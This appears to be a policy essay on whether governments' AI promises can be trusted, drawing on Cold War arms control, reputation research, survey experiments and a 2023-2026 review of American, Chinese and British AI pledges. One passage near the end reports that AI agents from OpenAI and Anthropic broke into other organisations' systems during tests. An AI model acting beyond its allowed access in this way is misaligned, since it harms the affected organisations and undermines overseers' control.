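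A Chinese promise to control what the country's companies sell or release, such as models that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, would probably follow the same pattern as its promises on missile exports. Outsiders should expect loose wording, sales that Beijing says it knew nothing about, and better laws after several rounds of penalties. That process took a decade or two with missiles, which would be too slow for a dangerous model that can be copied in an afternoon.

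A promise to restrain the security services, for instance from using AI to break into power grids, would resemble the 2015 pledge. Detected attacks might fall for a year or two if China's leaders feared sanctions, then return in a form that its diplomats could argue the promise never covered.

A promise to keep military decisions under human control most resembles China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China can sincerely repeat such a promise for decades without facing a situation that would test it, so observers would learn more from how Chinese units train and whether their drones keep a link to an operator.

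The incident channel would require the least of China, and it also has a precedent. In 1998 China and the United States set up a presidential hotline and agreed on annual talks between their navies and air forces. China suspended military contacts the next year over the embassy bombing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a favour that it can withdraw in protest. An AI channel would probably work for routine warnings, but calls could well go unanswered in a crisis.

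## How leaders and publics judge promises

When judging a rival's promise, leaders have often relied on what they already believed about the rival, or on the impression its leader made in conversation. In theory, they should look for acts that an insincere rival would avoid.

### What three governments noticed

Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), examined how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how American leaders judged the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare three explanations. The first is that observers judge a rival by actions that require it to give something up, such as joining a binding treaty or pulling troops out of a war. The second is that they judge it by whether its armed forces are growing. Her own explanation, "selective attention",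 is that leaders believe evidence that fits their existing views or is vivid, especially a face-to-face meeting, while intelligence services rely on what they know how to measure, which is usually weapons.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is a good test, because Moscow agreed to destroy more missiles than Washington and to admit inspectors. Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz became less suspicious that year, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted American terms. In the spring of 1988, Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, and these events persuaded them. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same events and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he wanted, but that this did not mean Moscow had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs".

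American intelligence agencies did not revise their joint estimate of Soviet aims until mid-1989. They thought the treaty left the Soviet Union able to fight a nuclear war, and that Gorbachev was making concessions to relieve a weak economy. Yarhi-Milo points out that their reasoning was partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer those intentions.

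Inspectors could confirm that the missiles were gone, but sceptics in Washington wanted to know what Moscow would do next. Similarly, verification of an AI agreement could show that a rival was keeping a particular promise, but it would probably not persuade a determined sceptic that the rival meant well.

Reagan also gave weight to acts that required very little sacrifice from Moscow. He had handed Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some received exit permits, he counted this among Moscow's "real deeds". After four summits he called Gorbachev a friend, and he partly credited that relationship for his new view of Soviet intentions.

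Neville Chamberlain had been similarly confident about Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, he wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his Cabinet colleagues pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken, but Chamberlain still believed Hitler would leave the rest of Czechoslovakia alone, as he had promised, if Germany got its German-speaking border regions. He changed his mind only when German troops marched into the rest of the country in March 1939.

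Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not assess whether her observers judged correctly. Reagan and Chamberlain each left meetings with a rival leader sure that they could read him, but only Reagan was right. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason to discount a leader's report that a rival seemed sincere.

Advisers could also draw opposite conclusions from an act that plainly required sacrifice. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said nothing else during his presidency had changed his opinion of Soviet goals so much. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal, because he thought he had reached an understanding with Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had already decided that Moscow had a grand design for expansion. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance called the invasion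 an aberration and thought its main motive was defensive. In terms of Bayes' rule, Vance and Brzezinski disagreed about the likelihood ratio itself, because Vance, unlike Brzezinski, thought a defensive Soviet Union might well have invaded.

Costly behaviour did move some leaders, so the archives do not refute the theory of costly signals. They suggest that the sender cannot choose which signals the other side will notice. But the evidence comes from only three cases. All of them show Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the dictatorships' archives are much less open. Chinese leaders may weigh American promises quite differently.

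If the selective attention thesis is right, the kind of AI promise affects who in a government will judge it. Intelligence services could count chips and data centres much as they counted missiles. A promise to keep humans in military decisions gives them little to count, so leaders could rely more on their own impressions, such as those Donald Trump and Xi Jinping formed of each other at their meetings in 2026. Analysts may also defer to a leader's impressions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled thinking that Carter might understand Brezhnev better because Carter had met him and Turner had not.

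### Do broken promises damage a state's reputation?

Governments worry a great deal about their reputations, but scholars disagree about whether others judge them by their past conduct. Most of the research concerns resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a crisis. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) summarises the sceptics' case. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found in 1977 that leaders seldom seemed to judge an opponent's resolve by what it had done in earlier crises. In 2005 Daryl Press concluded from case histories that leaders looked at whether an opponent had the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so, and that its past actions made no difference.

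Jonathan Mercer objected on psychological grounds in 1996 that a state gains a reputation only if observers attribute its actions to its character rather than its circumstances. People tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character while excusing the same behaviour in a friend. If they also explain a rival's good behaviour by its circumstances, the rival may earn very little trust by keeping its promises. American intelligence agencies reasoned this way when they attributed Gorbachev's concessions to a failing economy.

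Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that the sceptics had looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong places. Past actions may shape what observers believe about a state's interests, so a leader who talks only about interests may still be drawing on the past. Officials also rarely write down what their colleagues already know. Finally, a government known for backing down tends to avoid confrontations unless it has an unusual reason to stand firm, so a historian who studies only crises sees it at its most determined, and its bad reputation seems not to matter.

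Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which countries later became targets in military disputes and found that those that had backed down faced more challenges. This is better evidence about behaviour than a search for remarks in cabinet minutes, though a hidden factor, such as a divided government, might lead a country both to back down and to attract challengers. A sceptic replying to them in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, conceded that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to be believed in another.

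Resolve differs from honesty, since a state that always fights when challenged might still break every treaty it signs. Research on alliances is closer to the question of AI promises. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that countries that honour their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. This finding may not apply to promises between rivals, because allies usually want the same outcome.

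In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones argued that a state has several reputations rather than one, because it values some agreements more than others and finds some harder to keep. After a state breaks an agreement, others should therefore distrust it mainly on agreements that would be about as hard to keep, and on those it values no more than the one it broke.

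By this reasoning, Russia's secret work on the 9M729 missile is some evidence of whether it would secretly remove a human approval step from a weapon. In both cases the armed forces would gain something they wanted, and other countries would take a long time to find out. The missile work is much weaker evidence of whether Russia would answer a hotline after an AI accident, because it would give up little by answering and might prevent a war. China's return to commercial hacking is better evidence of whether it would keep a promise not to hack with AI than of whether it would keep a promise about nuclear launch.

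British officials in the 1930s show how this reasoning can go wrong. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he doubted Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of its fleet. Germany renounced the agreement only in April 1939, after taking Austria and Czechoslovakia. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden had drawn a broader conclusion when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, seeing fresh proof of "the scant respect paid by German Governments to the sanctity of treaties".

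Eden was closer to the truth, because Germany committed most of its breaches for a single aim, overturning the post-war settlement. Judging a state's reputation separately in each area makes sense when it breaks its promises for different reasons. An observer who wants to use a missile violation to predict whether a state will keep its AI commitments therefore needs some idea of why the state broke the missile agreement, and governments often disagree about that.

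### Testing signals on the public

Archives rarely show which piece of evidence changed a leader's mind. Survey experiments are better at isolating the effect of a single piece of evidence. Researchers give people a short scenario, vary one detail at random and compare the answers, so any reliable difference comes from that detail. But most respondents are ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, answering questions about an imaginary crisis. An official in a real crisis would know more, argue with colleagues and share the blame for a mistake.

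Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one might fear. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites a study of resolve in which members of Israel's parliament responded much as the American public did. But that study was about threats, and officials may be warier of promises. None of the experiments below concerns AI or varies whether outsiders can inspect compliance, so they cannot show how much verification would add to trust in an AI pledge.

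Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The scenario gave the signal's cost as 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Type of cost | Average rating, no cost | Average rating, low cost | Average rating, high cost |
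|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that every kind of signal can improve credibility when its cost is high, but that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. The evidence is weakest for installment costs, where a high cost did better than a low one but its advantage over no cost could be due to chance. Except with reducible costs, a low-cost signal was no more believable than a free one. If the same holds for promises of restraint, a token contribution to a shared AI testing programme might persuade a rival no more than a speech would.

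Only comparisons within a row are safe. A free threat is the same act in every row, yet its average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenario seems to have moved the answers by more than a point. Respondents were also told exactly what X had paid, whereas a real government has to guess.

Signals can fail even when players have money at stake. In earlier games that Quek ran, players with more reason to stand firm were more likely to pay for a signal, as theory predicts. But opponents gave way equally often whether or not a player had paid.

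### Would anyone expect a leader to pay for breaking a promise?

Making a promise in public adds to its credibility only if the rival believes that the leader's own people would punish a breach. Historians doubt that Nikita Khrushchev thought much about John F. Kennedy's voters during the Cuban missile crisis. Takei and colleagues tested the assumption in October 2025 by asking 1,404 American adults about a fictional country that objects to an American base next door.

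In some versions, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others the leader made no threat. After the empty threat, respondents were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's people approved. The drop was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans may therefore expect Xi to lose support at home if he visibly goes back on his word, even though he faces no competitive election.

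The experiment's scenario told respondents that the leader had backed down, but a public that never hears of a breach cannot punish it. In addition, the experiment tested a threat, and people may care less about a broken promise of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then joined it, but a later attempt to replicate that result failed.

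Foreign observers can penalize a broken promise in a different way, by refusing to believe the state next time. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this on 1,028 Americans in March 2018, using an imaginary future dispute with China. Respondents who read that China had broken its word in an earlier dispute believed its new assurances less, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. In that scenario, however, China had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have feared its aims as much as they doubted its honesty.

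*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also argues that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, since a strong state can always make new demands later. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint more than a weak one does. This would apply to whichever country leads in AI, and in an extreme form to the dominant United States that Patell and Guest imagine.

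A May 2024 experiment with 1,515 American adults separated the effect of breaking a promise from the effect of aggression. All participants read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, but only half read that this broke the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Reading about the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and cut the share who thought they would believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points. Americans thus lost more trust in a rival than in an ally for much the same conduct, as Mercer's account would suggest.

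But the breach did not clearly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government, and on several other measures it hurt China no more than Japan. People who think a rival is dishonest may still want to work with it on a shared problem, which is encouraging for the planned AI incident channel.

### Whose promise was it?

Some of the dispute over reputation may come from treating a country as one person with a long memory. In *Reputation for Resolve*, Danielle Lupton argues for studying the reputations of individual leaders. A reviewer in a roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for security scholars, calls the book an important contribution but considers the dispute unresolved.

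Renshon and colleagues compared the reputations of countries and leaders in two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and one about a detailed conflict scenario between the United States and Iran. They varied whether a country had stood firm or backed down in the past, whether the same leader was still in office, and how much influence that leader had over foreign policy. Respondents expected a country to repeat its past behaviour even under a new leader, but past behaviour affected their expectations about one and a half times as much when the same leader remained.

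The leader's share of the reputation was larger when the leader had more influence over decisions. Renshon and colleagues think observers should reason this way, because a record is most informative about whoever made the decision. In their view, even democratic leaders have more freedom in national security than in, for example, monetary policy.

By that logic, foreign governments should treat an American pledge on military AI largely as the president's, since Congress had no part in making it. They should expect a rule to be more likely to last if many agencies and companies have built it into their work. China is harder to classify. Xi dominates its foreign policy, so his successor might inherit less of his reputation than the Communist Party's long rule suggests.

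Foreign governments may also watch what a leader does at home. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus) argues that domestic choices can shape a leader's international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. If this is right, Beijing could judge an American promise to report AI incidents partly by how the White House treats its own model testers. The White House pushed out their new head after four days.

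## What governments did after their AI statements

The first international AI pledges are now three years old, so observers can compare some of them with what governments did next. This is easy to do badly. Someone who distrusts Beijing can call a new Chinese drone a breach, and someone who trusts it can call a Chinese safety institute compliance. It is fairer to write down five things about each pledge, and to settle the first three before looking at the evidence:

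1. What exactly the government said.
2. What it would do differently if it meant the pledge.
3. When that difference should appear.
4. What observers saw, and who reported it.
5. What else could explain what they saw.

Many pledges are too vague to test. Governments could honour the Bletchley Declaration, for example, without changing anything they did, so their conduct since 2023 cannot show whether they meant it. The pledges in the table are specific enough to check, though some are only barely so.

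| Pledge and period | What would differ if the government meant it | What happened by early December 2026 | Other explanations | Likeliest cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: humans take part in military decisions (2026) | Rules that let a person stop a weapon, and money to test it | An order to rewrite the rules, a new command for autonomous warfare | More drones need not mean less human control | The pledge may never have covered these plans |
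| China: weapons stay under human control (repeated in 2026) | A rule that excludes some weapon its army wants | More uncrewed weapons on show, no such rule | Military secrecy | No proven gap, because China reads the pledge narrowly |
| US: shared risk thresholds (2024 to February 2025) | Published thresholds | None appeared | Every other signatory missed the date too | Partly a change of government |
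| US: a framework for testing models before release (June to August 2026) | Officials finish it and use it | They finished it on time and kept it secret | Publication might help companies or attackers evade the test | No proven gap |
| China: safer AI and less misuse (from July 2025) | Tests for dangerous abilities, limits on risky exports | Rules for public chatbots, draft export controls | The rules also serve censorship and industrial policy | Hard to tell, since the main accusations concern other conduct |
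| Britain: binding rules for the most powerful models (from 2024) | A bill in Parliament | No bill | Fear of losing investment or annoying Washington | Changed priorities |

### American rules on autonomous weapons

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. International talks have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US military does have its own rule, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023. Its main requirement, according to a U.S. Department of War summary, is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

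This does not require anyone to approve each strike. A commander who sends a drone to attack any tank inside a marked area for the next hour has arguably exercised judgment. Since the 1980s, American warships have also carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own once the crew switches them on. Bessent's broadest account of the Shenzhen understanding, with humans involved in "any military decisions", was therefore untrue when he gave it unless switching on such a gun counts as involvement.

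The wording is so loose that policy changes are better evidence than any single weapon, and most of the changes in 2026 favoured speed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes several. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March. The administration also asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's main weapons-testing office by two thirds.

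On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A machine can meet that standard whenever an officer has authorised it to act alone, so the standard is weaker than a requirement for human judgment. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that the existing directive keeps autonomous weapons within geographical limits and ensures that people can stop them. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

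Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington. The Pentagon set the command's timetable on 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027 and that its mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers.

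A new command for drones does not contradict the pledge, because an uncrewed aircraft can have an operator on the ground. The proposed cut to testing is more worrying, because commanders cannot exercise much judgment over a weapon if nobody knows how it behaves in realistic conditions. The dispute with Anthropic is harder to interpret, because the Pentagon might want weapons that act alone, or it might only object to a supplier setting limits that the law does not. There is little sign that the Shenzhen remarks changed the Pentagon's plans.

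The revised directive will be better evidence than the new command or the dispute. An observer could compare it with the 2023 text to see whether operators must still be able to stop a weapon and whether senior officials must still review it before use. Congress may set some of these requirements itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it chose its targets. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would put the American commitment in the Lima statement into law. Liang thought the draft's chances were uncertain because the House version left more to the Pentagon.

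### China's policy and the A Coruña declaration

China made its own promise about weapons in February 2026, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. According to the official readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Chinese delegate Li Chijiang urged all countries to ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". Li also said China would use AI more in its military but would not join an arms race, and would be open about its policy.

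China has defined the weapons it opposes very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with features such as being impossible to stop after launch and being able to learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such weapons, so the proposal would leave China free to field drones that choose their own targets. At a parade in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots, but the display did not show how they operate.

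The REAIM summit's closing document isn't legally binding, has no deadlines or inspectors, and only "invites" governments, companies and others to act. It recommends that AI advising commanders "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", that chains of command be clear, and that new weapons undergo legal review. It also recommends that states consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

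Even so, the United States and China both declined to endorse it. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 signed there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Spain's Foreign Ministry now lists 45 countries in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including three with nuclear weapons: Britain, France and Pakistan. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, including the United States but not China.

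The refusals are only weak evidence about what either country plans to do with its weapons, even though refusing an easy promise looks bad. In the earlier example of 200 governments, a refusal was informative because nearly every sincere government signed. At A Coruña, about half the countries present did not sign, and many of those have no advanced military AI to protect. Some delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe had made their governments hesitate.

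The reasons that circulated in China came from Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, not from the Foreign Ministry. Jin wrote that the principles were vague, that the document could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI. Jin also accused the United States of refusing in order to protect its lead and keep its freedom of action. The accusation comes from a rival, but the phrase "any lawful use" makes it easy to believe. Jin added that neither country could verify compliance with such rules and that each feared the other would break them.

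Neither power has been keen to repeat its Lima pledge alongside other states. In 2025, about a year after the Lima statement, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. These governments may simply dislike letting states without nuclear weapons write rules for those that have them. Still, there has so far been no sign of the Lima statement growing into something wider.

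### American safety policy, 2023 to 2026

At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for when an AI model's risks become severe. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was one of the easiest summit pledges to check, because anyone can see whether thresholds have been set. The Paris statement contained none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

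Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks by then. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on American AI policy, reports that in January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI developers to test their models and share the results. A plan in July called for fewer rules, and an order in December targeted state AI laws. But the change of president cannot fully explain the missing thresholds, because countries that kept the same leaders did not produce any either.

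Policy tightened again in 2026 under the same president. On 2 June Trump signed the order on early access to the most capable models. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new model to a few partners whom officials approved one by one. Gao attributes the reversal to the growing risk that AI would help attackers break into computers. The summit pledges seem to have had little influence on either the loosening of 2025 or the tightening of 2026.

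The June order stated expressly that it did not create a licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao that the result was still "soft compliance", because a company could hardly refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk. Whether the government kept its word therefore depends on which promise is being judged, since it did more about safety than it had promised but gave companies less freedom.

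### The framework that nobody outside can read

The same order gave officials until 1 August to finish the secret test and a voluntary framework for early access. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials showed it to companies the next day and told them it would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

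Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text of the White House framework for testing AI models under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) gives the plaintiff's account in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the government now decides, without any legal authority from Congress, which companies may release their products. The government released 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they disclosed the framework only "very partly". CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the framework itself was still secret. Later that month, the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the documents it covered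 (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government's refusal to release its AI framework records is the best public evidence that the framework exists, because the government had to list what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account by the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the list, which contains 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, a day before the deadline. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority.

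The other 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, about which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards. This supports the view that the government is doing something real, but it does not show what the framework requires or whether any test has ever delayed a dangerous model.

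A more visible test will come from the voluntary safety accord that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed with the White House in September. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Trump saying that they would be "policing each other". The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

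In early January, anyone can ask whether each company has named an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and learn nothing about its models. These promises are also the companies', so the main evidence of the government's own sincerity will be what it does if a company misses a deadline.

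### China's safety promises and the American accusations

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for testing models for risk, sharing information about threats and preventing misuse. That February it had set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing universities and laboratories and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

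China regulates AI at home. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. American federal law has nothing comparable. But the assessments deal largely with what chatbots tell the public, including on political topics the Communist Party wants kept quiet, so Beijing would probably have wanted these rules even without a global plan. Compulsory tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would be much better evidence that Beijing meant the plan's language on misuse.

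On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies and gave preventing misuse as one aim. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Because a terrorist could most easily get a freely downloadable model, the controls seem to protect China's industry more than other countries. However, the exemption fits the action plan's promise to share AI with poorer countries, and the draft could change.

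Washington's main complaint is instead about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Much of the evidence comes from the American developers, which can see who has used their models and would gain from limits on Chinese competitors. In February, for example, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had sent its models millions of questions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

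Even if the accusation is entirely true, it is unclear which Chinese commitment was broken, or by whom. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though American developers' terms of use restrict it. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking covers theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports, so establishing a breach would require proof that distillation through false accounts counts as theft and that Beijing conducted or knowingly supported it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Their defence makes Beijing unlikely to punish the companies, but it is not an admission that the state directed them.

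The hacking accusations are also hard to match to a promise. American officials have accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into telephone companies to spy on politicians. China denies it, and in October 2025 it accused the American National Security Agency of hacking the institute that keeps China's official time. If both accusations are true, both governments spy, but neither has promised to stop. The attacks that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 come closer to breaching China's action plan, because a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state misused AI to carry them out. China denies responsibility, and the plan contains no rule for China's own spies.

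### Britain's missing bill

Before Britain's 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". More than two years later, ministers have not introduced a bill.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Burnham indicated that such international principles should come before a British law, Business Quarter reported in December. There is a case for this order, because international rules could stop companies from moving to whichever country has the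 weakest laws. But the original promise did not depend on other countries, and waiting for them to agree could postpone the bill indefinitely.

Labour's manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament made that an offence in 2025. The deepfake law had broad public support and did not deter any large investor, whereas binding rules for frontier developers would fall mostly on American companies whose money and goodwill the government wanted. Britain has also kept and funded its AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models, and it endorsed the A Coruña document. Ministers probably meant it when they promised a bill in 2024, but later gave other goals priority.

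### Scoring the pledges

Every year since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has scored how well the G7 countries keep their promises. Its analysts use public documents and news reports to give each government +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. They convert the average to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

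In June 2026 van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, published results for 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada the year before. Two of the 20 were mainly about AI:

| | Britain | United States | Average of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI | +1 | 0 | +0.75 (88%) |
| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 0 | +1 | +0.75 (88%) |
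| All 20 commitments | +0.80 (90%) | +0.45 (73%) | +0.61 (80%) |

Britain and the United States both score 75% on the two AI commitments, although Britain is well ahead overall. Two commitments are too few to support any further comparison. Both also lack what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called depth, since governments would have encouraged a profitable industry anyway. The AI commitment in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was no harder to meet, since it concerned AI in the workplace.

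Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments from the 2025 summit. Just over 67% of them, or about 47, were on AI. The analysts scored two of these, so the results depend heavily on which pledges they chose. For a longer period, *G7 France* reports average compliance of 74% across 22 assessed commitments on digital matters, AI and quantum computing combined, slightly below the G7's overall 78%. Britain had the highest compliance, at 90%.

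The group applies a clear coding rule to every member, which most commentary on AI pledges does not do. But its "work in progress" category is generous, because a government that had spent two years consulting on an AI bill might score 0, or 50%, without having placed any new limits on companies. The scores also leave out China, which is not a G7 member.

### Insincerity, a new government or weak control

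When a government has not done what it said, timing can help to identify the cause. If its conduct changed soon after a new leader took office, the change of government is the likely cause. This applies to the United States, which loosened its policy on testing within days of Trump's return and refused to endorse the A Coruña document after Biden's government had endorsed both earlier ones. A change of leader does not explain China's refusals, because Xi was in power when China signed in 2023 and when it declined in 2024. Something else changed, perhaps the text or China's relations with the West.

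Leaders who have lost control of an agency or a company usually have some reason to correct it once they find out, so their response to exposure can help identify weak control. Gao reported in August that the White House had not put any single official in charge of AI regulation, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both confirmed that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. If Washington failed to warn Beijing of an incident, weak control would therefore be a likely explanation. Chinese officials, by contrast, reportedly defended distillation, which suggests that Beijing accepts what the companies do, whether or not it could stop them.

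Insincerity is the hardest of the three to establish. The best evidence would be that the government already planned to break the promise when making it, as the Soviet Union did with its germ-warfare programme in 1972. The American case comes closest, because Washington was already planning its autonomous command when Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding. However, the Pentagon could argue that every one of its drones will have a responsible commander, so Washington may have been sincere but committed itself to very little.

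### When silence is evidence

Missing evidence counts against a government only if keeping the promise would probably have produced evidence that outsiders could see. Parliament publishes every bill, so we know Britain has not introduced an AI bill because none appears in its records. Outsiders would not expect to see the approval step in an army's drone software, so not seeing it is no evidence either way.

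The secret American framework falls between these cases. Suppose that 60% of governments with a serious framework would keep all of it secret, to stop companies or attackers from gaming the test, and that 80% of governments with an empty one would do the same. An observer who began with a 50% estimate that the framework was serious should lower it only to 43%. If a government with a serious framework could black out the sensitive lines and publish the rest, perhaps only 30% would withhold every page, and the estimate would fall to 27%. The US government says that it could not separate out any part fit to release and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the threshold that triggers a test, but less plausible for all seven pages. The 28 withheld messages to companies partly offset the suspicion, because a government with an empty framework would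 have little reason to send them.

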